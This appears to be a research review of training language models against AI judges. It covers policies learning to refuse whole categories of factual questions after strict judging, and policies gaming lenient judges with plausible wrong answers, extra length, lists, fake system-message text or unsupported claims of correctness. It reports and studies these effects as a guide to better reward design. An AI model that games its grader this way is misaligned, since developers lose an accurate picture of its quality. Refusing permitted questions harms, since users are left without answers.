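Yue and Vance trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An answer received a reward of 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" received 0.5. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of acceptance is above 50%. Each run trained a model with GRPO for 120 steps, usually on 750 questions from one of three datasets, then tested it on about 750 others. Most of the 814 runs differed in the grader.

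Some runs used the answer key as the grader. Others used one of five open judges of 8 to 13 billion parameters, which received the question and the model's answer and returned a probability that the answer was correct. Two further graders were Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge, and the open judge Qwen3.5-9B with the correct answer in its prompt. The researchers also built artificial graders and chose where these would make mistakes.

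A judge's threshold is the probability above which it accepts an answer. At a threshold of 0.5, Qwen3.5-9B accepted 80% of Llama's answers to questions from the PopQA dataset, including about half of the wrong ones. A policy trained with this threshold learns to answer nearly every question, so Yue and Vance raised each judge's threshold until it accepted 50% or 35% of the untrained model's answers. They also tried a key-matched threshold, at which the judge accepts as many answers as are correct according to the answer key.

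About 83% of Llama's answers on PopQA were right, so a judge that accepts only 35% of all answers must reject at least 58% of the correct ones (1 − 0.35/0.83), however well it can tell right from wrong. Three of the judges needed thresholds between 0.97 and 0.998 to accept only 35%, and they had rated most of the answers they rejected as probably correct.

### Errors on single answers

A lenient judge rewards some wrong answers, and the policy learns to repeat them on the questions where they earned a reward. Yue and Vance measured how far this spreads by comparing how often a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained on it with how often the other judges accepted them. The difference was 34 percentage points on training questions and 3 points on new ones. They ran a cleaner test with an artificial grader that accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, picked by a hash function so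 that they had no visible feature in common. After training, this grader accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers on training questions but only 35–36% on new questions, as expected by chance.

Leniency still does harm, because training does little to encourage a policy to abstain when wrong answers can earn rewards. Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions after training with Qwen3.5-9B as the judge at the default threshold, and 11 after training with the answer key.

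Correct verdicts on single answers had almost as little effect on new questions as incorrect ones. As a baseline, the researchers sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model and had it abstain on the questions where the fewest samples agreed, matching the trained model's abstention rate. They scored a right answer as 100, "I don't know" as 50 and a wrong answer as 0. Models trained with the answer key averaged 0.8 points below this baseline. Those trained with Sonnet averaged 0.3 points above it, and those trained with the judge that saw the correct answer averaged 1.0 above, but neither gain was distinguishable from zero. The trained model needs only one answer instead of 32, but it mostly uses information about its own uncertainty that it had before training.

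Yue and Vance also followed individual questions, because averages could hide facts a model had learned from its grader if losses elsewhere offset them. Per 100 new questions, training with these three graders corrected 1.5 to 2.0 answers and turned 1.1 to 1.5 correct answers wrong. A grader with no access to correct answers also caused some changes in both directions. Compared with that grader, the answer key added a net 0.4 correct answers per 100, Sonnet 0.8 and the judge with the reference 1.2. A reward can only favour answers a policy already produces, and for a question outside the training set, no verdict indicates which of those answers is right.

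### Capitals of former states

The PopQA training set had 17 questions about capitals of former states, and Llama answered 12 of them correctly. At the 35% setting, Qwen3.5-9B rejected 11 of those 12 answers. For example, it gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, below its threshold of 0.98.

To find out what the policy had learned from these verdicts, Yue and Vance wrote new questions about the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones. Before training, Llama correctly answered 187 of the former-state questions and all 65 of the others. After training with this judge, it refused 98% of those 187 and 1% of the 65. It no longer gave the capital of Yugoslavia or South Vietnam, but it still gave the capital of Kazakhstan. With three other judges at the same setting, it refused 89–94% of the former-state questions. The Qwen model refused 53–82% of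 those it had answered before training.

Some of this loss comes from strictness alone. The researchers also trained models with the answer key, but rejected correct answers at random until these models abstained as often as those trained with the judges. Llama then refused 50% of the former-state capitals and Qwen refused 19%. To isolate the effect of the twelve training answers, the researchers replaced the judge with a fixed copy of its rejections and changed only the verdicts on those twelve.

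| Rejections copied from | Former-state answers rejected | Llama refuses | Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, 35% setting | 0 of 12 | 31% | 15% |
| | 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
| | 8 of 12 | 91% | 81% |
| | 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, key-matched threshold | 0 of 12 | 5% | not tested |
| | 12 of 12 | 90% | not tested |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence that the twelve verdicts caused the refusals, because the grader is lenient at this threshold and general strictness can explain very little. Each figure in those rows averages three runs, which gave 0%, 1% and 13% when the grader accepted all twelve answers, and 79%, 93% and 100% when it rejected them.

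The trained models could still name most of the capitals they had refused to give. Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know" during generation, so that each model had to give its best answer. Across the four judges at the 35% setting, Llama then gave the right capital for 95% of the former states it had refused, and Qwen for 90%. A few answers did change. When asked for the capital of the Ottoman Empire, four of six Llama runs gave Edirne, an earlier capital, instead of Constantinople. Over all new questions, models trained with Qwen3.5-9B at this setting lost 1.8 points of accuracy when they had to answer everything, so strict judging mostly changed whether they answered.

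The effect extended beyond questions about capitals. After training with a judge, Llama refused to answer 83% of the new "In what country is X?" questions that it had answered correctly and almost unanimously before training. The figure was 42% after equally strict random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key. At the key-matched threshold, though, the judges caused no more of these refusals than random rejections did.

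### Why overall scores miss the loss

A developer would probably check accuracy and the share of questions the model refuses. Neither shows that the model has stopped answering a category of question, because a strict judge mostly shifts refusals from some kinds of question to others. At the 35% setting, models trained with the judges refused 25.5 questions they had previously answered correctly per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for models trained with random rejections that produced the same abstention rate. In the test with twelve hand-set verdicts at the key-matched threshold, the Llama models that refused 90% of the former-state capitals abstained on 6% of ordinary test questions, compared with 8% for the models that still answered that category. Their reward measured by the answer key was lower, at 71.4 against 74.1, but a developer couldn't tell from a drop of that size which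 questions the model had stopped answering.

The problem can appear at a threshold a developer might reasonably choose. With Qwen3.5-9B or Mistral-Nemo-12B as the judge at the key-matched threshold, Llama earned about as much true reward as at the default threshold and gave a third as many wrong answers. But it also refused an average of 42% and 38% of the former-state capitals, respectively, with single runs ranging from 10% to 68%. With the other two judges, it refused only 3% and 7% at this threshold.

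Yue and Vance recommend that, before training, developers score the model's most consistent answers with the judge and count the rejections for each kind of question. For Llama at the 35% setting, this count ranked the affected kinds moderately well (rank correlation 0.65), but at the key-matched threshold the correlation was only 0.14. Developers therefore also need to break down refusals by kind of question after training, which works only for kinds that somebody has thought to separate.

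An answer key can do similar damage. The key for NQ-open is a list of short strings, and it rejected 37–39% of the answers that a separate audit counted as right. Those rejections were spread over all kinds of questions, and the models learned to abstain in general. Llama abstained on 70% of new questions, and four of six Qwen runs answered "I don't know" to every question.

### A policy more extreme than its judge

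The trained models refused many answers that their own judges would have accepted. For instance, the judge OLMo-2-13B rejected 84% of Llama's correct former-state capitals and 46% of its correct present-day ones at the 35% setting. The Llama models trained with it refused 89% of the former-state capitals and 5% of the present-day ones, so training turned the judge's tendency to reject former-state capitals more often into an almost fixed rule.

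The rewards partly explain the refusals. Suppose the policy can tell that a question is about a former state but can't predict whether the judge will accept a correct answer. OLMo-2-13B accepts 16% of correct answers to these questions, so a correct answer earns 0.16 on average, while a refusal earns 0.5. The best strategy is then to refuse every question about a former state. For present-day states, a correct answer earns 0.54 on average, so it is slightly better to always answer. This reasoning predicts the direction of the effect but not its size, and Yue and Vance report that a rule based only on expected reward did not explain the differences between judges. Small samples also matter. At the key-matched threshold, Qwen3.5-9B would have rejected only 30% of Llama's correct former-state capitals, but it had rejected six of the twelve in training, and Llama refused 42%.

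Training can also exaggerate a mild preference when the policy has no option to abstain. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the best policy for training with a KL penalty of weight β, when a share p of the raters prefers a given output:

probability after training ∝ probability before training × p^(1/β).

If the starting model produces two outputs equally often and 60% of raters prefer the first, then with β = 0.1 the odds become (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the trained model gives the first output 98% of the time. A trained model can also strongly favour one output because the starting model already did. In the formula of *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), a starting model that gives one of two outputs 99% of the time still does so after training with a reward model that scores both equally. A bias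 already present in the starting model can't explain the missing capitals, since the starting models answered those questions.

### Five judges and no judge

A majority vote among several judges failed to remove the rejections when it was strict, because the judges made the same mistakes. Yue and Vance trained models with a vote of their five open judges, made strict enough to accept 35% of answers. This vote distinguished right from wrong answers better than any single judge, but it still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve former-state answers. The trained models refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the capitals they had previously answered. The judges' mistakes also overlapped on PopQA, where, if one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76–88% of cases. A more lenient vote rejected only two and four of the twelve former-state answers,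 but nobody trained a model with it.

Their alternative used no judge. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the answer key for the question. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. Across six combinations of model and dataset, training with this reward came within 0.2 points of training with the real answer key, with a 95% interval from 1.1 points below to 0.7 above. Qwen refused 9% of the questions about former-state capitals, and Llama refused 11%.

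The method depends on agreement between samples being a good sign of correctness, and for Qwen on TriviaQA it was not. Answers on which 20 to 25 samples agreed were right only 47% of the time, and the trained model scored 3.4 points below the one trained with the answer key. Raising the requirement to 27 samples fixed this, but finding the right number requires some labelled questions. Too strict a requirement also brings back the original problem. When all 32 samples had to agree, Llama refused 59% of the questions about capitals of former states. A better grader still helped where one was available, since training with Sonnet scored 2.0 points higher on average than training with the model's own vote and caused none of these refusals.

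All of this evidence comes from one preprint, which used 7–8B models, short factual questions and two to six runs for most settings. Three smaller models showed the same pattern more weakly. The main runs used a KL penalty. Without it, 22–94% of the policies' answers to new questions changed, so the finding that single answers have little effect elsewhere may not hold for heavier training. Yue and Vance also looked for a similar effect in open-ended requests, but that task could not test for it because the judges' rejections of harmless answers didn't concentrate in any category.

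### Length and layout

A policy easily picks up its judge's preference for a certain form of answer, because it can write long answers or bulleted lists whatever the question is. Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted correct answers and also most wrong answers of at least five words. All eight models trained with it gave longer answers to new questions. In one run with a smaller model and no KL penalty, the policy answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, because its judge accepted it. A change of form can also help. After training with OLMo-2-13B, Llama answered NQ-open in full sentences, and the audit accepted its new answers to about a third of the questions it had previously got wrong, although some of those verdicts were generous.

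Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had earlier found the same for layout in *From Lists to Emojis*. Given pairs of answers that differed in only one feature, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs and the version with emojis in 86.75%. They then trained reward models on preferences that GPT-4 had labelled, and added a few pairs in which the preferred answer contained a list. When these added pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. Llama 3 8B models trained against such reward models used more bold text and lists on prompts they had not trained on. The effect was stronger when the reward model kept scoring new answers during training than when it scored one fixed set at the start.

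The choice of judge also affects how long the trained model's answers are. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same medical questions and rubrics with different judges. Its answers averaged 1,610 characters before training. Afterwards they averaged 3,016 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, 3,869 with GPT-4o mini, 4,260 with DeepSeek-V3.1 and 4,742 with gpt-oss-120b. With a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, the model trained with gpt-oss-120b scored 0.208 on a sample of HealthBench, below the untrained model's 0.266, because nearly all its answers reached the limit. On the full English set with a limit of 8,192 tokens, it scored 0.322 against the untrained model's 0.257, so training with this judge had improved the model in a way that the shorter limit hid. *QUBRIC* (2026) also reports that a Claude Sonnet judge rewarded longer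 answers and caused more of the trained model's outputs to reach the token limit, although overall quality was similar with all three judges tested.

Extra length, unlike a lost category, is easy to measure, so developers can penalise it directly. When Liu and colleagues added a length penalty to training with GPT-4o mini, the average answer fell to 1,815 characters and the HealthBench score rose from 0.296 to 0.314. Part of that gain may come from avoiding the 1,024-token limit. Length control also matters when a model judges its own answers. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), switching it off made responses longer and raised the ordinary win rate, but lowered the length-controlled one. *SERL* (2025) counts only comparisons between answers of similar length and gives the shorter answer a larger reward when it wins.

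## How training exploits a judge's mistakes

In Yue and Vance's factual tests, the wrong answers that a judge accepted hardly spread beyond the training questions. A judge accepts other wrong answers because of features that a policy can reproduce on any question, such as a fluent solution with an error in its last line. Training makes those features more common, so the judge's score rises on new questions while true quality stays the same or falls.

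### Rising scores and falling quality

The best-known demonstration, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), used trained reward models rather than prompted judges. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human raters. It compared pairs of answers written by OpenAI's GPT-3 models, and the researchers used its preferences to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. As they optimised policies against these proxies, the proxy scores kept rising after the gold scores had peaked and begun to fall.

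With d again the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting policy's gold score set to zero, two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d (α − β log d)

In both formulas, α sets how much quality improves per unit of distance early on, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks as the policy moves away. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 candidates per question. For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy score eventually rises roughly in proportion to d, so it doesn't show where the gold score peaks.

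The paper connects the two terms to different forms of Goodhart's law. The slope of the proxy score is greater than α, and the difference is the ordinary loss from selecting on an imperfect measure. β mostly reflects outputs so unlike the proxy's training data that the proxy no longer scores them properly. Under reinforcement learning, larger proxies had a smaller β but almost the same α, so they mainly delayed the decline in the gold score and made it gentler. A KL penalty acted like stopping training early, which explains why it did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance.

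The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. They also compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The larger policy had less to gain from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one's.

How far optimisation stays worthwhile depends on how much data the proxy has learned from. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Its theory limits the possible gain in gold score to

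σ √( 2 × min[ K, log(1 + 2pM) ] ),

where σ is the spread of gold scores among answers, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithmic term, moving the policy further cannot raise this limit. More data raises it, but slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%. The best gold scores in the experiments followed the predicted curve closely, although for the smallest proxies a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy.

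These formulas describe scorers trained on comparisons, whereas a developer who prompts a general model to act as a judge has no such dataset to enlarge. The gold standard was itself a model, so the curves would not show any error it shared with the proxies. The 2022 paper warns that its curves may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which its own policies could not do. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, correcting for length, a known bias, in the training objective did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

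### A model trained on its own verdicts

Zhou used a prompted judge on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with known whole-number answers, so that true quality could be measured without relying on another model. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was both policy and judge. In each of two rounds, it generated four answers to each of 128 training questions, then graded every answer from 0 to 1 without seeing a correct solution. Answers graded 0.5 or higher were accepted. DPO then made the accepted answers more likely relative to rejected answers to the same question.

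A program measured accuracy by checking whether the policy's final answers to 1,319 test questions exactly matched the hidden answer key. Averaged over three runs, the judge's acceptance rate on these questions rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. The gap between the two grew from 0.51 to 0.74.

The starting acceptance rate follows from the judge's error rates. Before training, the judge accepted 96.4% of correct answers and 65.1% of wrong ones, even though its prompt told it to solve each problem independently. With an accuracy of 0.209, the identity for acceptance gives

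0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716.

About 72% of the accepted answers (0.515 out of 0.716) were therefore wrong. If the training questions were similar, most of the answers that DPO treated as good examples were wrong too. In the run with the smallest effect, the false-positive rate then rose from 0.651 to 0.906 while the true-positive rate hardly changed, so nearly all the increase in acceptance came from wrong answers.

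The same model wrote and judged the answers, so training might have made its judging more lenient. Zhou ruled this out by having the untrained model judge the new answers. On 128 test questions, the untrained judge's false-positive rate rose from 0.65 on the old wrong answers to 0.89 on the new ones. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model it rose from 0.44 to 0.93, so the judge that was stricter at first ended up accepting more wrong answers. The accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than before training, so a preference for length can't explain the result. They had a clean structure but wrong arithmetic.

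Zhou also repeated the training with exact match as the reward, using the same algorithm and data. The judge-truth gap moved by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose by 0.03. With the judge as the reward, acceptance rose by 0.14 in this comparison and accuracy stayed flat. The inflation therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not from DPO. But the control shows that this policy had little to gain from two rounds of training, even with a perfect reward.

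### The limit set by accuracy

A judge can accept at most 100% of outputs, so its acceptance rate can exceed true accuracy by at most 1 − accuracy. Zhou uses this limit to explain why some settings were much more vulnerable than others.

| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | 1 − accuracy | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
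| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, a harder GSM8K variant, normal reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

Zhou's headline result depends on deliberately keeping the model's accuracy low, by switching off its thinking mode and asking for a final answer with only a brief trace. When the policy could reason normally, its accuracy was 0.76 to 0.88 and the gap was only 0.09 to 0.13. The gap was small because there were few wrong answers left for the judge to accept. In the normal-reasoning run shown in the table, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training.

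Accuracy can also be low when reasoning isn't suppressed. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 30% of recent programming problems while reasoning normally. Before any training, it already accepted its own programs at a rate 27.5 percentage points above their true pass rate on hidden tests.

If acceptance and accuracy are measured on the same outputs, the limit on the gap between them follows from arithmetic alone, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The empirical claim is that training leaves accuracy unchanged, which would let a developer calculate the largest possible gap before training. If training lowers accuracy, the gap can exceed that value.

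Training against a weak judge didn't always lead to gaming. With Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, three of five runs raised acceptance by 16 to 21 points without improving accuracy, but the other two showed no inflation. A single run without gaming is therefore poor evidence that a judge is safe to train against. Zhou also tried panels of judges, but they still accepted many of these wrong answers. A judge that had to commit to its own answer first rejected almost all of them.

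### Separate judges of several sizes

A model that grades its own work may be unusually easy to fool. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used separate models for the policy and the judge. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters that had learned the solution format from 2,000 GSM8K examples. Before reinforcement learning, they wrote out their reasoning and solved 33% and 61% of the test problems, respectively, so no special format held their accuracy down.

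Wang used eight open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters as judges. Each received a problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and had to reply yes or no without any reasoning of its own. The reward was based on how strongly the judge favoured "yes". Wang trained twelve pairings of policy and judge with GRPO for at least 150 steps, with two to four runs per pairing and no KL penalty.

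No pairing's average accuracy rose by more than 3.7 points at any checkpoint, which is about one standard error on the 200 test problems. Acceptance rose in all eleven pairings where Wang recorded it.

To measure how far each judge was open to exploitation, Wang set its threshold so that it accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers at the start, then calculated

fooled fraction = (current FPR − starting FPR) ÷ (1 − starting FPR).

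A value of 0 means the judge accepts wrong answers no more often than before, and a value of 1 means it accepts all of them. For the Qwen2.5 7B judge and the smaller policy, the false-positive rate rose from 0.16 to 0.47, so the fooled fraction was 0.31/0.84, or 0.37. The table gives the results for the smaller policy, with the fooled fraction averaged over steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | Acceptance, start to step 150 | Accuracy, start to step 150 | Fooled fraction |
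|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% to 100% | 33% to 2% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% to 100% | 33% to 9% | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% to 91% | 33% to 11% | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% to 91% | 33% to 25% | 0.82 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 59% to 94% | 33% to 21% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% to 88% | 33% to 30% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% to 58% | 33% to 33% | 0.37 |

The weakest judges made the policy worse. With OLMo-2 1B as the judge, the policy lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems, while the judge accepted almost everything it wrote. The final gap between acceptance rate and accuracy was 98 points, compared with the 67 points that Zhou's limit would have allowed at the starting accuracy, so a developer who used that limit to calculate the worst case before training would have underestimated it.

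A policy's accuracy might stay flat under a judge because the policy is too small to improve under any reward. To check this, Wang trained both policies with the correct answers as the reward, in two runs each, and tested them on 500 problems. The larger policy improved by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its failure to improve under the judges was due to their verdicts. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9), so its flat accuracy under the better judges may reflect its own limits. Those limits don't explain its collapse under the weakest judges, because its accuracy was still 32% at step 150 when correct answers were the reward.

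In both Wang's and Zhou's experiments, even a perfect reward added only a few points. These experiments show clearly how a judge's acceptance can diverge from accuracy, but they provide less evidence about tasks where a policy still has much to learn. On such tasks, a judge's correct verdicts might produce a real improvement before its mistakes dominate, as in the 2022 curves.

### What changed in the policies' answers

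The training logs in Wang's experiments could easily have misled a developer. The accuracy of answers sampled during training rose in eleven of the twelve pairings, and with the smaller policy it rose from about 22% to as much as 47%. Wang checked four of these pairings at step 50, comparing randomly sampled answers with those the policy gave when it always chose the most probable next token. With the smaller policy and the Qwen2.5 3B judge, accuracy had risen by 13 points on the sampled answers but changed by only 0.4 points on the others. The policy was mostly giving its preferred answer more consistently, which isn't evidence of new ability. It isn't a sign of gaming either, because the same effect appeared early in training when the policy was rewarded for correct answers.

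The accepted wrong answers looked like ordinary attempts. Wang and a language-model agent read 220 of them. The first error was a wrong plan, such as a missing step, in 127 answers, a calculation error in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. In one answer, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the Qwen2.5 7B judge accepted it. A reader who checks only for strange or padded outputs would miss such answers.

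Zhou found that wrong answers produced by training also fooled judges from other model families. Wang found a weaker effect. Llama 3.2 3B accepted hardly any more of the wrong answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen2.5 judge, but it was partly susceptible to those that had fooled the larger Qwen2.5 judges. Some gaming therefore exploits weaknesses specific to one judge, and a different judge can expose it.

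### Judge strength and the gap between judge and policy

Within each model family, the policy fooled the larger judge less. But judges of similar size differed between families. Among those with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the fooled fraction was 0.37 for Qwen2.5, 0.67 for Llama 3.1 and 0.85 for OLMo-2.

These results could depend on the judge's own skill or on its lead over the policy. If the lead is what matters, a developer could keep a fixed judge safe by using it only on weaker policies. Wang measured the judge's skill by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A guessing judge has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. Wang then defined the capability gap as

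logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(x) = log[ x ÷ (1 − x) ].

A larger capability gap did not protect the judge in this comparison. The gap was 2.40 for the 0.5B policy with the Qwen2.5 3B judge, and 1.49 for the 1.5B policy with the 7B judge, because the policy was also much stronger. The 3B judge's fooled fraction still reached 0.5 sooner, after about 26 steps compared with 90 for the 7B judge, and later levelled off higher, at 0.82 compared with 0.41. A second comparison of two pairings, chosen in advance for the same purpose, had a result in the same direction.

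Across the twelve pairings, judges with a higher AUC tended to have a lower final fooled fraction (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The fooled fraction's correlation with the capability gap was −0.30, and its interval included zero. This suggests that the judge's own skill is the better explanation, but doesn't establish it, because the interval for the difference between the two correlations reached zero and the pairings share judges and policies, so they are not independent. AUC also left much of the variation in the fooled fraction unexplained. The Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B judges had almost the same AUC on the smaller policy's answers, 0.844 and 0.842, but their fooled fractions were 0.82 and 0.67.

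The experiment didn't test a policy that was clearly stronger than its judge. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved 58.5% of the test problems itself, close to the policy's 61%. Wang cites work by Kenton and colleagues (2026) in which gaming got worse specifically when the judge was the weaker model. The two findings are compatible, because the gap in ability might matter only when the judge is weaker than the policy. Wang fixed the design of each stage before running it but added several of the analyses afterwards. He discloses that Claude Opus 5.5 ran the computations and wrote the manuscript under his direction.

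### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

A judge usually has several weaknesses, and a policy does not find all of them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which one a policy would exploit first. Their judges had the correct answer in the prompt, which should prevent most of the errors in Zhou's and Wang's experiments, but some judges given the correct answer still accept responses that contain no answer. They studied 14 kinds of these responses, including stray punctuation, random characters, text posing as a system message, unsupported claims of correctness, and opening phrases with no reasoning after them.

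GRPO can reinforce such a response only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the flaw × share of those that the judge accepts.

Exposure is the expected number of wrong responses of one kind that the judge rewards in each training step. Zhou had used a similar product to rank whole settings by risk, multiplying the share of answers that are wrong by the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts.

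The base policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced any of the 14 flaws in only 19 of 174,760 responses, which was too rare for an experiment. There was also no exploitation within 300 steps in three control runs without added flaws. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with flawed ones. They divided the flaws into three groups, and each flaw made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, depending on its group. They rotated these doses among the groups over three versions of the policy, so every flaw appeared once at every dose. This made how often the policy produced a flaw unrelated to how readily a judge accepted it, which might not be true of a naturally trained policy.

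The 36 main runs used seven judges and maths problems with whole-number answers. At regular checks during training, Lyu and colleagues measured the share of all outputs that had a given flaw, were wrong and were accepted by the judge. They counted a run as exploited once this share was at least 5 percentage points above its starting value at two successive checks. Twelve runs met this test, and in all of them the first flaw to do so was the one with the highest exposure. That flaw had the highest false-positive rate in 6 runs and was the policy's most frequent flaw in 2. In 5 runs, it ranked first only on the product of the two measures.

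In one smaller test, the policy made a false claim of authority in 2.13% of its responses and gave an empty explanation of why it was right in 0.59%. The judge accepted 61% of the claims and 90% of the explanations. With 256 responses per step, the exposure, or expected number of accepted flawed responses per step, was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3 for the claims and 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.4 for the explanations. The policy exploited the claims of authority first, although an audit of the judge alone would have identified the explanations as the greater weakness. Lyu and colleagues ran six such tests, with two added flaws in each, and recorded their predictions beforehand. In all six, exposure correctly predicted which flaw the policy would exploit first and the period in which exploitation would begin.

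The false-positive rate still predicts which flaws will be exploited nearly as well as exposure does. Across all flaws in 24 of the main runs, it separated exploited from unexploited ones with an AUC of 0.937, compared with 0.974 for exposure. Exposure is mainly better at predicting which of several flaws that the judge readily accepts will be exploited. It also helps predict when exploitation begins, since doubling a flaw's exposure roughly halved the number of steps beforehand.

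### Hard questions and later flaws

Whether a policy exploits a flaw can depend on how hard it finds the training problems. Lyu and colleagues ran 12 matched pairs of runs that differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy for the policy. The policy exploited a flaw on the hard problems in seven pairs, and never on the easy ones.

GRPO's scoring helps to explain this, because it compares each response with others to the same question. When the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight responses, each accepted response receives an advantage of

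√[ 7(1 − q) ÷ (8q) ].

If the judge accepts only one of eight responses, that response gets an advantage of 2.5, but if it accepts seven, each gets only 0.35. A flawed response to a hard question may be the only one accepted, and training then reinforces it more strongly than on an easy question, where correct answers earn the same reward. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the responses to hard problems and nearly two thirds of those to easy ones, so an accepted flawed response received about 2.6 times the advantage on the hard problems. The two sets of problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

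Training makes a flaw rarer if the judge accepts it less often than it accepts the policy's responses overall, because the flaw then earns a negative advantage on average. A flaw that the judge accepts only slightly more often than average gains little. In four runs, the researchers blocked a flaw by rule and used exposure to predict which flaw would replace it. The prediction was right in three runs. In the fourth, the predicted flaw never spread, which may be because the judge accepted it on 30% of problems, compared with 26% of the starting policy's outputs overall. Blocking the flaw that had won before delayed the start of exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps, because the policy found another one.

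Exposure predicts only the first flaw that training exploits. Once most of a group has that flaw, the average reward is high, and a different flaw becomes more common only if the judge accepts it even more often. In six runs, a second flaw later passed the test for exploitation, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. An audit done before training can't predict these later flaws because the frequencies it measured no longer apply.

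Lyu and colleagues trained one small policy on one kind of task and looked for 14 flaws that other researchers had already described. In the main runs, about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples were flawed. The experiment therefore shows which known flaw a policy exploits first once it produces several of them, but not how often exploitation begins without flawed fine-tuning examples. The 12 successful predictions also come from only three fine-tuned versions of the policy. The six smaller tests help with both limitations, because each had its own version and flawed responses made up less than 4% of the fine-tuning examples.

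### Why a judge's accuracy is a poor guide to its safety as a reward

Developers normally test a judge on outputs from an existing policy, which can leave out the outputs that matter most in training. One of Lyu and colleagues' judges had been fine-tuned from another to verify answers, and it had higher balanced accuracy on the policy's own responses (97.9% against 93.3%). Yet the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems and the other judge in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted stray punctuation as a correct answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other. The base policy rarely produces any of the 14 flaws. A test set of 1,000 of its responses would contain an average of 0.1 responses with one, so the accuracy figure could hardly reflect them.

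Training changes how often each error occurs, even if the judge never changes. Suppose one output in 1,000 has a flaw that the judge always accepts. The flaw lowers the judge's accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little to notice. If training makes half the outputs flawed in this way, the same judge is wrong at least half the time.

The judges in Zhou's and Wang's experiments accepted many ordinary wrong answers from the start, so their errors were not rare in this sense. An overall accuracy figure can hide common errors too. If a policy is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate. Such a judge looks adequate on easy questions but fails on hard ones, where the policy makes more mistakes and developers have the most reason to train it. Training against an accept-or-reject verdict does not correct the problem later, because when the judge accepts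 every answer in a group, they all get the same reward and a correct answer has no advantage over a wrong one.

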